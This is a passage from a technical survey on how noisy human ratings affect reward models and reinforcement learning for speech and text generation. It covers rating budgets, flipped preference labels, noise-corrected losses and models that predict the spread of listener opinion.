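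In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of noise on film recommendations, using Reddit requests that were each answered by an average of 5.3 people. An existing method rewarded a model's list of films for matching one person's answer, and the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the values used for training. The researchers prove that if the scale of the rewards is fixed, averaging the reward over everyone who answered reduces the variance of the training update without changing its expected value. In one comparison with the scale fixed, the model's list included 21.8% of people's suggestions after 2,000 training steps with averaging, compared with 20.4% without it.

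The paper's preferred method, which rewards a film if anyone suggested it, needed only 25 to 53% as many steps to match the older method's result at 2,000 steps. For three model sizes, its lead after 2,000 steps was about 1.5 percentage points. When training continued until neither method improved, the lead shrank to between 0.1 and 0.8 points. This fits the theory that random variation mainly slows learning. The extra answers were free, but each extra opinion of a speech clip requires another rating.

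In an earlier simulation, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained translation systems on single automatic scores with random errors added. When the errors were as large as those in real people's ratings, the systems improved about 30% less. Errors with a fifth of that variance had no effect, and neither did rounding the scores to six or more levels. Making the scores consistently harsh or generous usually reduced the improvement by less than 10%. The systems trained on each sentence only once, so errors had little opportunity to average out. The simulated errors were also independent, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people consistently misjudge a certain kind of translation.

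### What a reward model learns

Developers often train a reward model to minimise the squared difference between its prediction f and the listener's rating r. For clips that look alike to the model, the average squared difference is

(m − f)² + v,

where m is the mean rating of those clips and v is the variance of their ratings. The model cannot change v, so its best prediction is m. If four similar clips receive one rating each, of 2, 4, 4 and 5, predicting their mean of 3.75 gives an average squared error of 1.19. Predicting 3.5 or 4 gives 1.25. A reward model can therefore learn average opinion without ever seeing two ratings of the same clip, as long as it has enough similar clips. With too few, a flexible model may memorise individual ratings, errors included.

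More data doesn't remove errors that depend on a clip's features, because those errors become part of m. Suppose two voices are equally good, but one listener is a point stricter than everyone else. This listener rates half the clips in voice A and a tenth of those in voice B. Voice A's average is then 0.5 points too low and voice B's is 0.1 too low, so the reward model learns to score A 0.4 points lower than B.

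Reinforcement learning would then favour voice B whenever the generator can choose the voice. If every clip in a GRPO group has the same voice, subtracting the group's average removes the error. It doesn't remove errors caused by features that vary within a group, such as speed or loudness. Assigning clips to listeners at random prevents strict listeners from being linked to particular features, but a taste shared by the whole panel still affects the rewards.

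### One rating each for more clips

Suppose a developer can afford B ratings and collects k ratings per clip, so the ratings cover B/k clips. Let v_clip be the variance in quality between clips and v_error the error variance of one rating. If all the errors are independent, the estimated mean quality of the generator's clips has a variance of

v_clip / (B/k) + v_error / B = (k × v_clip + v_error) / B.

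This is smallest when k = 1, because every additional rating averages out some listener error, but only a rating of a new clip also reduces the effect of which clips the developer happened to choose.

Collecting k ratings per clip instead of one multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)R, where R is the reliability of a single rating. This is the design effect from the previous section, with ratings grouped by clip rather than by listener.

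| Ratings per clip | Clips covered by 10,000 ratings | Variance if R = 0.12 | Variance if R = 0.25 | Variance if R = 0.50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 1.36 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.08 | 3.25 | 5.50 |

*Variances are relative to one rating per clip.*

Rating the same clip repeatedly is most wasteful when ratings are reliable, because a second rating then adds little. The same reasoning applies to policy gradients and to simple reward models that add up the effects of a clip's features. For such a reward model, v_clip includes only the quality differences that the features don't explain. If the features explained all the differences, collecting one rating per clip or ten would work equally well for the same total number of ratings.

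The calculation assumes that new clips are free, which is nearly true of synthetic speech. If each clip costs c times as much as a rating, the best number of ratings per clip is about √(c × v_error / v_clip). At a reliability of 0.25, if a clip costs the same as a rating, the best number is between one and two.

Khetan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for classification, but results elsewhere are less clear. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on labelling objects in images and concluded that repeated labels don't always help much but could be useful when the budget is small. The formula describes an average, but a neural network trained on a few thousand noisy labels may memorise them instead of averaging them.

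One rating per clip is also a poor choice for a test set, where each clip needs an accurate score, and it cannot measure how much listeners disagree about a clip. If the developer has few listeners, the number of ratings per clip hardly matters. With 20 listeners and an offset variance of 0.16, listener offsets alone add 0.16/20 = 0.008 to the variance of the mean, over 100 times what the formula gives for 10,000 single ratings of clips like those from Shen and colleagues.

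### Picking the best of several clips

Some developers generate several versions of a sentence and keep the one with the highest score, either to train on it or to pair it with the worst. This favours clips with lucky errors. If quality and errors follow bell curves, a clip that scores x points above average is expected to be only R × x points better than average. The highest of n scores exceeds the average by

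cₙ × σ / √R,

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, such as 1.03 for n = 4. Multiplying by R gives the winner's true advantage:

√R × cₙ × σ.

Perfect scores would give a gain of cₙ × σ, and rating errors multiply that gain by √R, where R is the reliability. When R is 0.25, half the gain is lost, and the winner's measured advantage is four times its real one.

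The table shows how a developer could use 16 ratings on one sentence, given a reliability of 0.25 and a quality standard deviation of 0.41, the values estimated for the dialogues from Shen and colleagues.

| Clips | Ratings per clip | True gain from picking the best | Gain suggested by its score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

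Choosing by single ratings is almost as good as any other plan for finding a good clip, but the winner's rating greatly overstates its quality. Measuring that quality would require ratings from new listeners. Extra ratings are more useful if the developer has only four clips, since collecting four ratings per clip instead of one would raise the gain from 0.21 to 0.32.

When a reward model picks the clip, the correlation between its scores and true quality replaces √R. But the model's errors are often systematic, and choosing from more clips makes it more likely that the chosen clip has a feature the model overrates.

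### Flipped comparisons

Suppose 90% of listeners prefer clip A to clip B, but a fifth of all answers come out backwards because people press the wrong button or confuse the order of the clips. If p is the true share who prefer A and e is the flip rate, the share of answers that favour A is

p′ = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) × p + e.

If listeners prefer one clip to another with probability p, and each recorded preference is flipped with probability e, the clip wins a recorded comparison with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this is 0.74. A reward model trained on pairs represents a preference as a score gap equal to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so the flips reduce the gap from 2.20 to 1.05. Collecting more pairs would make the estimate of the smaller gap more precise but would not restore the original gap.

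The clips stay in the correct order as long as e is below one half, but the smaller gaps still affect training. The penalty that keeps the generator near its starting point doesn't shrink with the gaps, so it becomes larger relative to the reward and the generator improves less. Flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. If B leads a third clip, C, by another 2.20, the true gap between A and C is about 4.39, and flips reduce it to 1.34. The measured gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to 2.09, so no set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

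A surprising vote may come from ordinary rating error rather than a flip. With the rating errors used above, listeners rank two clips in the wrong order about 40% of the time when their quality differs by 0.3 points, 19% when it differs by one point and 4% when it differs by two. The reward model's formula allows for this by predicting nearly even votes between similar clips, but it doesn't allow for people who press the wrong button when the better clip is obvious.

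### Why direct preference optimisation can overfit

For a pair in which the listener chose A, DPO minimises

log(1 + e^−d),

where e is now the mathematical constant, and d measures how much training has raised A's probability relative to B's, scaled by β. The loss is 0.69 at d = 0, 0.13 at d = 2 and 0.02 at d = 4. It keeps falling as d grows, so a single label never tells the generator to stop. If ten people judged the pair, seven chose A and the developer trained on all ten votes, the loss would be lowest at d = 0.85.

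A generator can raise d easily. With β = 0.1, a d of 0.85 means that A's probability has risen about 4,800-fold relative to B's. But a generator that builds each clip from 500 small units of sound could do this by changing each unit's relative probability by an average of 1.7%. It can therefore fit an individual pair without learning much about good speech in general.

If the data contain many similar pairs with conflicting labels, the generator cannot fit them all and tends towards the average preference. Rating errors are most dangerous when the generator is trained repeatedly on the same few pairs. Wrong labels also gain influence as training continues. Once the generator favours A with d = 2, a label for A has a weight of 0.12 in the update, while a label against A has a weight of 0.88. The label against A may be a mistake or reflect a minority taste.

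Stopping training early limits the damage. Label smoothing also helps by treating each choice as if 80% of listeners would make it. The loss is then lowest at d = 1.39, so training stops pushing d above that value.

### Correcting for known flip rates

A noise-corrected loss adjusts for flips without changing the labels. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss if the label says A is better, and L(B) the loss if it says B is better. When the label says A, the corrected loss is

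[(1 − e) × L(A) − e × L(B)] / (1 − 2e),

where e is again the flip rate. At a rate of 0.2, this equals 1.33 × L(A) − 0.33 × L(B). If A is truly better, 80% of labels produce this loss and 20% produce its mirror image, and the average is exactly L(A). A reward model trained on enough pairs therefore learns what it would have learned from clean labels.

The correction increases the variance, especially when the flip rate approaches one half and the formula divides by almost zero. The minus sign also lets the loss on a single pair fall below zero without limit, so memorising labels lowers the loss even more than before. The correction works best when the model sees many similar pairs.

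Correcting for a flip rate also assumes that each pair has a correct answer. If 30% of listeners sincerely prefer B, correcting for a 30% flip rate would treat their ratings as mistakes and train the reward model as if everyone preferred A.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applies a related correction to rewards of 0 or 1. It shows that flipped rewards multiply the expected update by 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the chance that a bad answer is rewarded and the chance that a good answer isn't. This holds exactly for Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't rescale the result. The table shows a small language model's accuracy on school maths problems after training with deliberately flipped rewards.

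| Bad answers rewarded | Good answers unrewarded | Share of the update left | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 74.3% | |
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

The model lost only 12 points when flipped ratings removed 70% of the expected update. The correction made the updates the right size on average but also magnified their random errors, so it recovered only about half of that loss.

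A second model scored 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also improves generalisation, but there may be a simpler explanation. Once the group's average is subtracted, the correction only multiplies the rewards by a constant, which makes the penalty for leaving the starting point weaker relative to the rewards. The same change might have improved the result with perfect rewards too.

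### Dividing by the group's spread

Ordinary GRPO takes the difference between each clip's rating and the group's average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. The ratings 4, 3, 5 and 3 become +0.30, −0.90, +1.51 and −0.90. If the ratings are 4, 4, 4 and 3, the last clip gets −1.73, a stronger push than any in the first group. But the only evidence against that clip is a one-point difference, which could easily be a listener's error.

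Averaging more ratings doesn't prevent this. Suppose ten people rate each clip and the averages are 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9. The last clip's average is lower only because one listener rated it one point lower, but it again gets −1.73. The division gives that one rating the same effect it would have had without averaging.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each reward as true usefulness plus noise. The table applies this to single ratings and to a reward model with much smaller errors.

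| Source of the scores | True spread | Error | True spread after division | Error after division |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single ratings, varied clips | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Single ratings, similar clips | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Reward model, similar clips | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Reward model, nearly identical clips | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

*All figures are standard deviations, assuming large groups.*

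Single ratings vary so much that dividing by their spread changes the errors only slightly. A reward model's scores can lie much closer together. When the clips in a group are nearly identical, dividing by the spread of their scores makes errors of 0.1 almost ten times larger, so that group changes the generator as much as any other. The problem could grow during training if the generator's clips become more alike. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language models that act as agents, similarly derives that the minimum error in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt, if the noise stays the same.

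Dr. GRPO avoids the problem by leaving out the division. DAPO drops groups in which every reward is the same, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). That doesn't help with groups whose scores are nearly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch instead would keep updates small for groups with small differences.

Removing the division helped in some experiments but not others. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, leaving it out improved results when the rewards were noisy and varied continuously, but made little difference for maths problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1. In the film experiments by Li and colleagues, group scaling slightly raised the result for the averaged reward, from 21.95% to 22.53%, but one run with that combination broke down after about 850 steps. Later runs, which also controlled the length of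 the model's lists, trained normally.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also cancels the simple correction for flips, because that correction multiplies all the rewards, and therefore their standard deviation, by a constant. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without flips. With two real reward models, this raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% and from 72.4% to 75.2%. Their comparison also included the simple correction, which by their own argument should have changed nothing, but with the first reward model it scored 72.8%, 3.7 points below no correction. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be as large as the reported gains.

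### Ratings of machine translation

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports one of the first tests with real human ratings, which was in translation. Sixteen people rated 800 English translations of German sentences on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs. Agreement was low for both, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for how each person used the scale raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28.

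The researchers trained one reward model on the average adjusted rating of each translation, with squared error as the loss, and another on the pairs. The table shows how each kind of reward changed the translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Training signal | BLEU |
|---|---:|
| None (original system) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings used directly | 27.5 |
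| Reward model trained on human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on automatic scores of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Automatic scores for every new translation | 32.5 |

Replacing human ratings with automatic scores, which had no random error, improved the reward model's result by only 0.1 BLEU. Scoring every new translation added another 4.3. The small number of rated translations therefore seems to have limited training much more than errors in the ratings did. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters increased alpha to 0.51 but left BLEU at 28.1.

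This is weaker evidence for single ratings for two reasons. If all 16 people rated every translation, the averages had a reliability of about 0.86, so averaging had already removed most of the error. The reward models also trained on 90,000 automatically scored translations, about four fifths of their training examples.

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried training on 148,000 star ratings from shoppers for about 70,000 translated product titles. This was closer to the single-rating case, with roughly two ratings per title, and the training failed. Kreutzer and colleagues blame unreliable ratings, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the case as an example of noise that may prevent learning completely. Independent errors should partly cancel across that many ratings, so either the useful signal must have been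 very weak or the ratings must have reflected something other than translation quality.

### Noise that varies by example

A single flip rate is unrealistic for human judgements because people make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones. Two 2026 methods for training reward models on text let the rate vary. Both use optimal transport, which measures how different two collections are by matching their members so that the total difference between matched members is as small as possible.

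Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, introduced SelectiveRM, which tries to leave out bad labels. It matches labelled examples with the reward model's predictions, favouring pairs in which the texts have similar meanings and the label is close to the prediction. It has to match only a set share of the examples, so it can ignore those whose labels contradict the predictions for similar texts. The reward model then trains on the matches, and the process repeats. The method worked best when the share was roughly the proportion of correct labels.

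The researchers flipped labels in three datasets and tested the reward models on unflipped labels. They report R², the share of the variance in the true labels that the predictions explain. SelectiveRM raised it from 0.09 to 0.31, from 0.40 to 0.46 and from 0.64 to 0.77. The gains were smaller when the researchers used these reward models to train language models. One model's score on a safety test rose from 0.727 to 0.745, and another's from 0.953 to 0.965.

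The method assumes that good labels agree with those of similar examples, so for speech it might discard the votes of listeners who enjoy an unusual reading. Automatic estimates of noise have the same limitation, because some of the labels they flag may be honest differences of opinion. Software that looks for suspicious labels flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, one of the three datasets, but 47.8% of SHP, another collection of human preferences.

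*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the labels but needs a small set of trusted ones. A second model predicts two flip rates for each example, one for good answers marked bad and one for bad answers marked good. CleanRM estimates the true labels from these rates, then uses optimal transport to compare the estimates with the trusted set. It adjusts the predicted rates until similar texts have similar labels in both sets, then trains the reward model with a noise-corrected loss that uses each example's rates.

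The researchers kept 5% of the clean training data as the trusted set and flipped labels in the rest at rates that varied by example. The table shows R² on clean test data.

| Dataset | No correction | One flip rate for all examples | A flip rate for each example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

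*A negative value is worse than predicting the average label every time.*

Varying the rate accounted for nearly half of the improvement on HelpSteer and more than half on the other two datasets. CleanRM also improved language models trained with GRPO, raising one model's score on the same safety test from 0.67 to 0.79 and another's from 0.52 to 0.70.

These results show that a noise model works well when it matches the actual noise. The researchers created the flips, and every example had a known label of good or bad, but listeners' ratings have five levels and there may be no single right answer. A trusted set for speech would have to come from larger panels. A reliability of 0.80 requires 12 ratings per clip, as calculated earlier, so a trusted 5% of 10,000 clips would take 6,000 ratings. Rating each of the remaining clips once would take 9,500.

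## Predicting the spread of ratings instead of one score

Correcting labels makes sense only if each clip has a right score. When listeners genuinely disagree, a developer can instead train a model to predict the range of ratings a clip would receive. The main designs differ in their inputs, their outputs and how the loss treats each rating.

| Input | Output | Loss for one judgement |
|---|---|---|
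| A clip and a listener's identity | That listener's score | Squared error |
| A clip | A mean and a variance | How improbable the rating was under that bell curve |
| A clip | A distribution over possible means and variances | The same, averaged over the possible bell curves, plus a penalty |
| A clip | A distribution of any shape | How improbable the rating was under that shape |
| Two clips | The chances of better, tie and worse | How improbable the verdict was |

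*"How improbable" means the negative logarithm of the probability or probability density.*

### One prediction per listener

*MBNet* (2021) describes two networks that train together. The mean network takes a clip and predicts its average rating, m. The bias network takes the clip and one listener's identity, and predicts how far that person's rating will be from the average, b. The loss is

C(m, average rating) + 4 × C(m + b, listener's rating),

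where C is the squared error, except that errors of up to half a point count as zero. The exception is there because a listener who gives two clips a 4 may not think they are equally good.

The training data came from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, in which 267 people rated clips but only four rated each one, so some clips may have had stricter raters than others. The rank correlation between predicted and actual clip scores was 0.647, compared with 0.611 for the older MOSNet. The mean network alone reached 0.633, so listener identities explain only part of the gain.

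A further test checked whether the bias network had learned real differences between people. When the network received the identities of the four listeners who had rated each clip, the correlation rose from 0.647 to 0.740. With random identities, the correlation fell to 0.527. The correct identities also reduced the squared error from 0.426 to 0.339, so about a fifth of the original error came from which four people rated the clip. A single rating would depend even more on who gave it.

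Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *LDNet*, used one network that takes a clip and a listener's identity and predicts that listener's rating. To score a new clip, it averages its predictions for all M listeners in the training data:

score = (1/M) × Σ f(clip, listener j).

The same simulated panel then rates every clip. Scoring BVCC clips this way with MBNet reduced the squared error from 0.669 to 0.492 but left the rank correlation at 0.765. The simulated panel corrected the level of the scores but not their order, so training that compares clips with one another would gain little from it.

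LDNet reached 0.791 on BVCC clips, but only 0.734 when it used the same kind of audio network as MBNet. Better audio processing therefore mattered more than the new way of handling listeners. Another version added an imaginary listener whose rating of each clip was the clip's average. This helped more on BVCC, which has eight ratings per clip, than on the 2018 data, which has four. If each clip had only one rating, the imaginary listener's rating would be the same as the real listener's.

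Both designs can learn offsets from single ratings only if each person rates many clips, as in BVCC, where listeners rated 187 on average.

A model that learns only a fixed offset for each listener predicts the same spread of ratings for every clip. To find the clips that divide listeners, it also has to learn their tastes. Even then, its predictions leave out rating noise, because training with squared error fits it to each listener's average response.

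*The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024) applied this approach to emotion ratings. Its model predicted every annotator's ratings and smoothed them into a distribution, and the result was more accurate than that of models that learned only the distribution. The model predicted how energetic an emotion seemed better than how positive it seemed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *It HAS to be Subjective* that modelling annotators individually requires a fairly small group with many ratings each, which large crowdsourced datasets rarely provide.

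### A mean and a variance

A model can predict spread without knowing who the listeners are. For each clip it outputs a mean m and a variance σ², and for a rating r the loss is

½ log σ² + (r − m)² / (2σ²),

leaving out a constant. The first term discourages large variances, and the second discourages errors that are large relative to the predicted variance. In the previous section, four similar clips had one rating each, of 2, 4, 4 and 5. The loss for those clips is lowest at a mean of 3.75 and a variance of 1.19. The model has learned a spread even though nobody rated any clip twice.

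But the predicted spread may not reflect disagreement between listeners. Suppose a set of clips sounds alike to the model, and half of the ratings are 2 and half are 4. Every clip might divide listeners evenly, or half of the clips might contain a faint click that the model misses, with all listeners rating those clips 2 and the others 4. With one rating per clip, the data look the same and the predicted variance is 1 in both cases. Having a second listener rate some of the clips would distinguish the two cases, because two ratings of the same clip would differ half the time in the first case and never in the second.

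Single ratings also can't check the variance predicted for a particular clip. If the model predicts a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.5, and the only listener gives a 5, that rating is compatible with almost any variance. If ratings follow a bell curve, the variance of k ratings typically differs from the true variance by a fraction √(2/(k − 1)) of the true value, which is 47% for ten ratings and 27% for 28. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 200 ratings of that clip. Single ratings of 200 similar clips would measure the group's variance about as precisely, but that variance would include any quality differences between the clips that the model had missed.

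### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers divide a model's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the ratings that would remain however much data the model had, such as lasting disagreement between listeners. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little data, for example when a clip is in an unfamiliar language, and more data reduces it. The division depends on the model, because a network that cannot detect faint clicks in a clip will treat their effect on ratings as random, while a better network could learn it.

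In *Uncertainty-Aware Mean Opinion Score Prediction*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) estimated both kinds of uncertainty for speech quality. They trained a model to predict a mean and variance using the loss above. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running the model 25 times on the same clip and switching off a random half of the units in certain layers each time. The variation in the outputs measures the model's uncertainty.

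They then calibrated the aleatoric part. Predicted variances are well calibrated if, among clips with a predicted variance of about 0.2, the squared errors also average about 0.2. The researchers multiplied every predicted standard deviation by one number, chosen on separate data:

√(average of (actual score − predicted score)² / predicted variance).

If squared errors were on average 1.44 times the predicted variances, rescaling would multiply each predicted standard deviation by 1.2. On BVCC, rescaling reduced the average gap between predicted variance and squared error from 0.046 to 0.034. It cannot correct a model that assigns high variance to the wrong clips, because it doesn't change how the clips rank by variance. Still, the ranking was informative, because discarding the predictions with the highest variance left a more accurate set.

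These results concern the model's errors and provide little evidence about disagreement between listeners. The test compared predictions with the average of eight ratings. Individual BVCC ratings of the same clip have a variance of about 0.63, so the squared error of 0.203 would not have been possible against single ratings. Averaging eight ratings leaves a squared error of about 0.08. The remaining 0.12 was mostly the model's own error, and a well-calibrated predicted variance has to include it.

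The same problem makes one comparison in the study misleading. A rival method, trained to match the spread of listeners' ratings, had a calibration error of 0.75. Even if it had predicted that spread perfectly, its calibration error would have been nearly 0.4, because the spread, which averaged about 0.63, is a different quantity from the method's squared errors, which averaged 0.25.

The epistemic estimates were modestly useful for detecting unfamiliar speech. When an unfamiliar clip was compared with a familiar one, the better estimate was higher for the unfamiliar clip 64% of the time for Mandarin synthetic speech and 77% of the time for noisy or cleaned-up speech. Guessing would give 50%. A reward model needs to detect unfamiliar speech because the generator it trains keeps producing new kinds. Huang and colleagues argue in *MOS-Bench* that almost every practical use of a quality predictor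 involves unfamiliar data. The winner of the 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge reached a correlation of 0.959 with listeners on familiar kinds of speech, but when the 2023 challenge tested predictors only on unfamiliar kinds, most teams did poorly on at least some of them.

### Deep evidential regression

Running a model 25 times for every clip is slow. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed estimating both kinds of uncertainty in one run. Their network doesn't commit to one mean and variance but outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, that describe how plausible different means and variances are:

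σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β,

μ follows a bell curve with mean γ and variance σ²/ν.

Together these form a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. The best guess for the clip's mean is γ. The number ν acts like a count of earlier observations, so a high ν means that the network is confident about the mean. The uncertainties follow from the formulas

aleatoric = β / (α − 1),

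epistemic = β / (ν × (α − 1)).

Averaging over every possible mean and variance gives the predicted distribution of a rating. It is a Student's t, which looks like a bell curve but makes extreme ratings more likely. Its centre is γ, it has 2α degrees of freedom, and its squared scale is β(1 + ν)/(να). Its variance is the sum of the two uncertainties:

β × (1 + ν) / (ν × (α − 1)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this distribution's density at the actual rating, plus a penalty for being confidently wrong:

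λ × |r − γ| × (2ν + α),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Consider two sets of outputs, both with γ = 3.5 and α = 3.

| β | ν | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total variance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The top row describes a familiar clip on which listeners disagree, and the bottom row describes a clip that is unfamiliar to the network. Both rows give the same Student's t, so a single rating can't distinguish them. Only the penalty separates them, and it always pushes ν down. In the limit, this would attribute all the variance to epistemic uncertainty, even if listeners really disagreed.

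Other researchers have raised the same concern. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites an analysis by Meinert and colleagues that found such a degenerate solution and attributed the method's practical success to how training happens to proceed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that the epistemic part may not vanish even with unlimited data, though by definition it should. Amini and colleagues found that the method predicted well on nine standard datasets, but their measures there depend on the overall prediction and don't check the split.

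One rating per clip cannot resolve the ambiguity, but two could if the loss treated them as draws from the same bell curve, because the correlation between them depends on ν. The total variance is safer to use, since the ratings determine it. Chen and colleagues used this total to give uncertain clips less weight in training, so their measure combines listeners' disagreement with the model's uncertainty.

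### Distributions with two peaks

A bell curve and a Student's t each have one peak, so if half the listeners give a clip a 1 and half give it a 5, both curves centre on 3, a rating nobody gave. Wu and colleagues avoid this with a conditional normalising flow. One network takes the clip and outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve for a hidden number z. A second network, which must be reversible, turns z into an opinion v, which the model rounds to the nearest whole number.

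The second network can stretch some parts of the bell curve and squeeze others, which is how one peak becomes two. As a simple illustration, let z have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let

v = 3 + 2 × tanh(5z).

The function tanh rises steeply from −1 to 1 around zero, so most values of z give an opinion near 1 or near 5. The table compares the flow's resulting ratings with those from a bell curve that has the same mean (3) and standard deviation (1.87).

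| Rating | Flow | Bell curve |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 42% | 21% |
| 2 | 6% | 18% |
| 3 | 4% | 21% |
| 4 | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 42% | 21% |

The transformation is the same for all clips. For a clip that nearly everyone likes, the first network would move the bell curve to the right. If it set the mean of z to 1.5, about 90% of simulated listeners would give a 5.

Because the transformation is reversible, the model can work backwards from a rating to the z that would have produced it. The density of an opinion v is the density of that z, multiplied by how much the transformation squeezes or stretches the distribution there. The loss is the negative logarithm of this density, averaged over the clip's ratings. The exact probability of a 4 would be the area under the density curve between 3.5 and 4.5, but Wu and colleagues approximate it with the density at 4, which could be rough where the curve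 bends sharply.

To test the flow, they drew 100 simulated ratings for each item and compared their standard deviation with that of the real annotators' ratings. This measures disagreement directly, unlike the calibration test based on squared errors. They report that the method reproduced average scores, whole distributions and disagreement better than alternatives such as evidential regression, in tasks that included speech quality. The standard deviation alone cannot confirm that listeners form two groups, because a single group with widely spread ratings can have the same standard deviation. Likelihood can confirm it, but only with enough ratings. On a five-point scale, a model could also represent two groups without a flow by predicting the probability of each score.

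A flow model can be trained on single ratings, but its predictions have the same ambiguity described earlier. Two peaks in the predicted distribution may mean that two groups of listeners rate the same clip differently, or that the model cannot distinguish between two kinds of clip that receive different ratings.

### Better, tie or worse

Given a pair of recordings, a model can predict the chances that listeners will prefer A, prefer B or call a tie. Huo and colleagues built SpeechCritic, a judge for translated speech, around such predictions. They used 315 human-labelled comparisons to guide a machine labeller, which then produced the training data for a smaller judge. In those 315 comparisons, listeners chose the better of two Japanese versions and also compared them on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. They could call a tie on any of these qualities.

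The researchers first screened 14 automatic measurements against the human verdicts. The ones they kept included voice similarity, the difference in emotional energy and speech recogniser errors. No measurement, including the naturalness predictor UTMOS, predicted verdicts on audio faults better than a guess based on how common each verdict was.

For each remaining quality, a small model takes the gap between the two clips' measurements, gives each verdict a score and converts the scores to probabilities:

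chance of a verdict = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all three verdicts.

Suppose a gap of d gives A a score of d, a tie 0.5 and B −d. With no gap, these scores give A a 27% chance, a tie 45% and B 27%. With d = 1, the chances are 57%, 35% and 8%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the chance the model assigns to the panel's verdict. Because that verdict is a majority, the model predicts what a panel would decide rather than the share of listeners who would agree. For example, if 70% of listeners preferred A and none called a tie, a panel of three would choose A 78% of the time.

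The labeller, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, received these probabilities as hints alongside the audio and could overrule them. Without hints, it called a tie in 20% of verdicts on individual qualities, while people did so in 55%. The hints reduced its average error in the frequency of ties from 35 to 25 percentage points. Its F1 score on individual qualities, which combines missed and false verdicts and weights all three outcomes equally, rose from 42% to 49%. Its accuracy on the overall winner fell from 71.3% to 69.9%, a difference that chance could explain.

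It then labelled 11,824 comparisons. Huo and colleagues filtered these and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on 7,840 of them. They also tried distillation, in which the small model learns to match the word-by-word probabilities of a teacher model that has notes on the right answer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. The table shows accuracy in picking the overall winner.

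| Training | All comparisons | Strong agreement | Split panels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13.1% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Imitating the machine labels | 69.5% | 81.8% | 52.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 85.7% | 52.2% |
| Distillation from a larger model | 73.8% | 87.3% | 54.7% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 85.9% | 56.9% |
| *Estimate for an ideal judge* | *85%* | *96%* | *70%* |

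*"Strong agreement" is mostly unanimous panels of three, and "split" is mostly two to one.*

The untrained model did so badly mainly because it declared ties where the rules required a winner. After training, the judges did well when listeners agreed but were close to guessing on the 120 comparisons where listeners disagreed. With that many comparisons, the standard error of one model's accuracy is about 4.6 points, so 52% is indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

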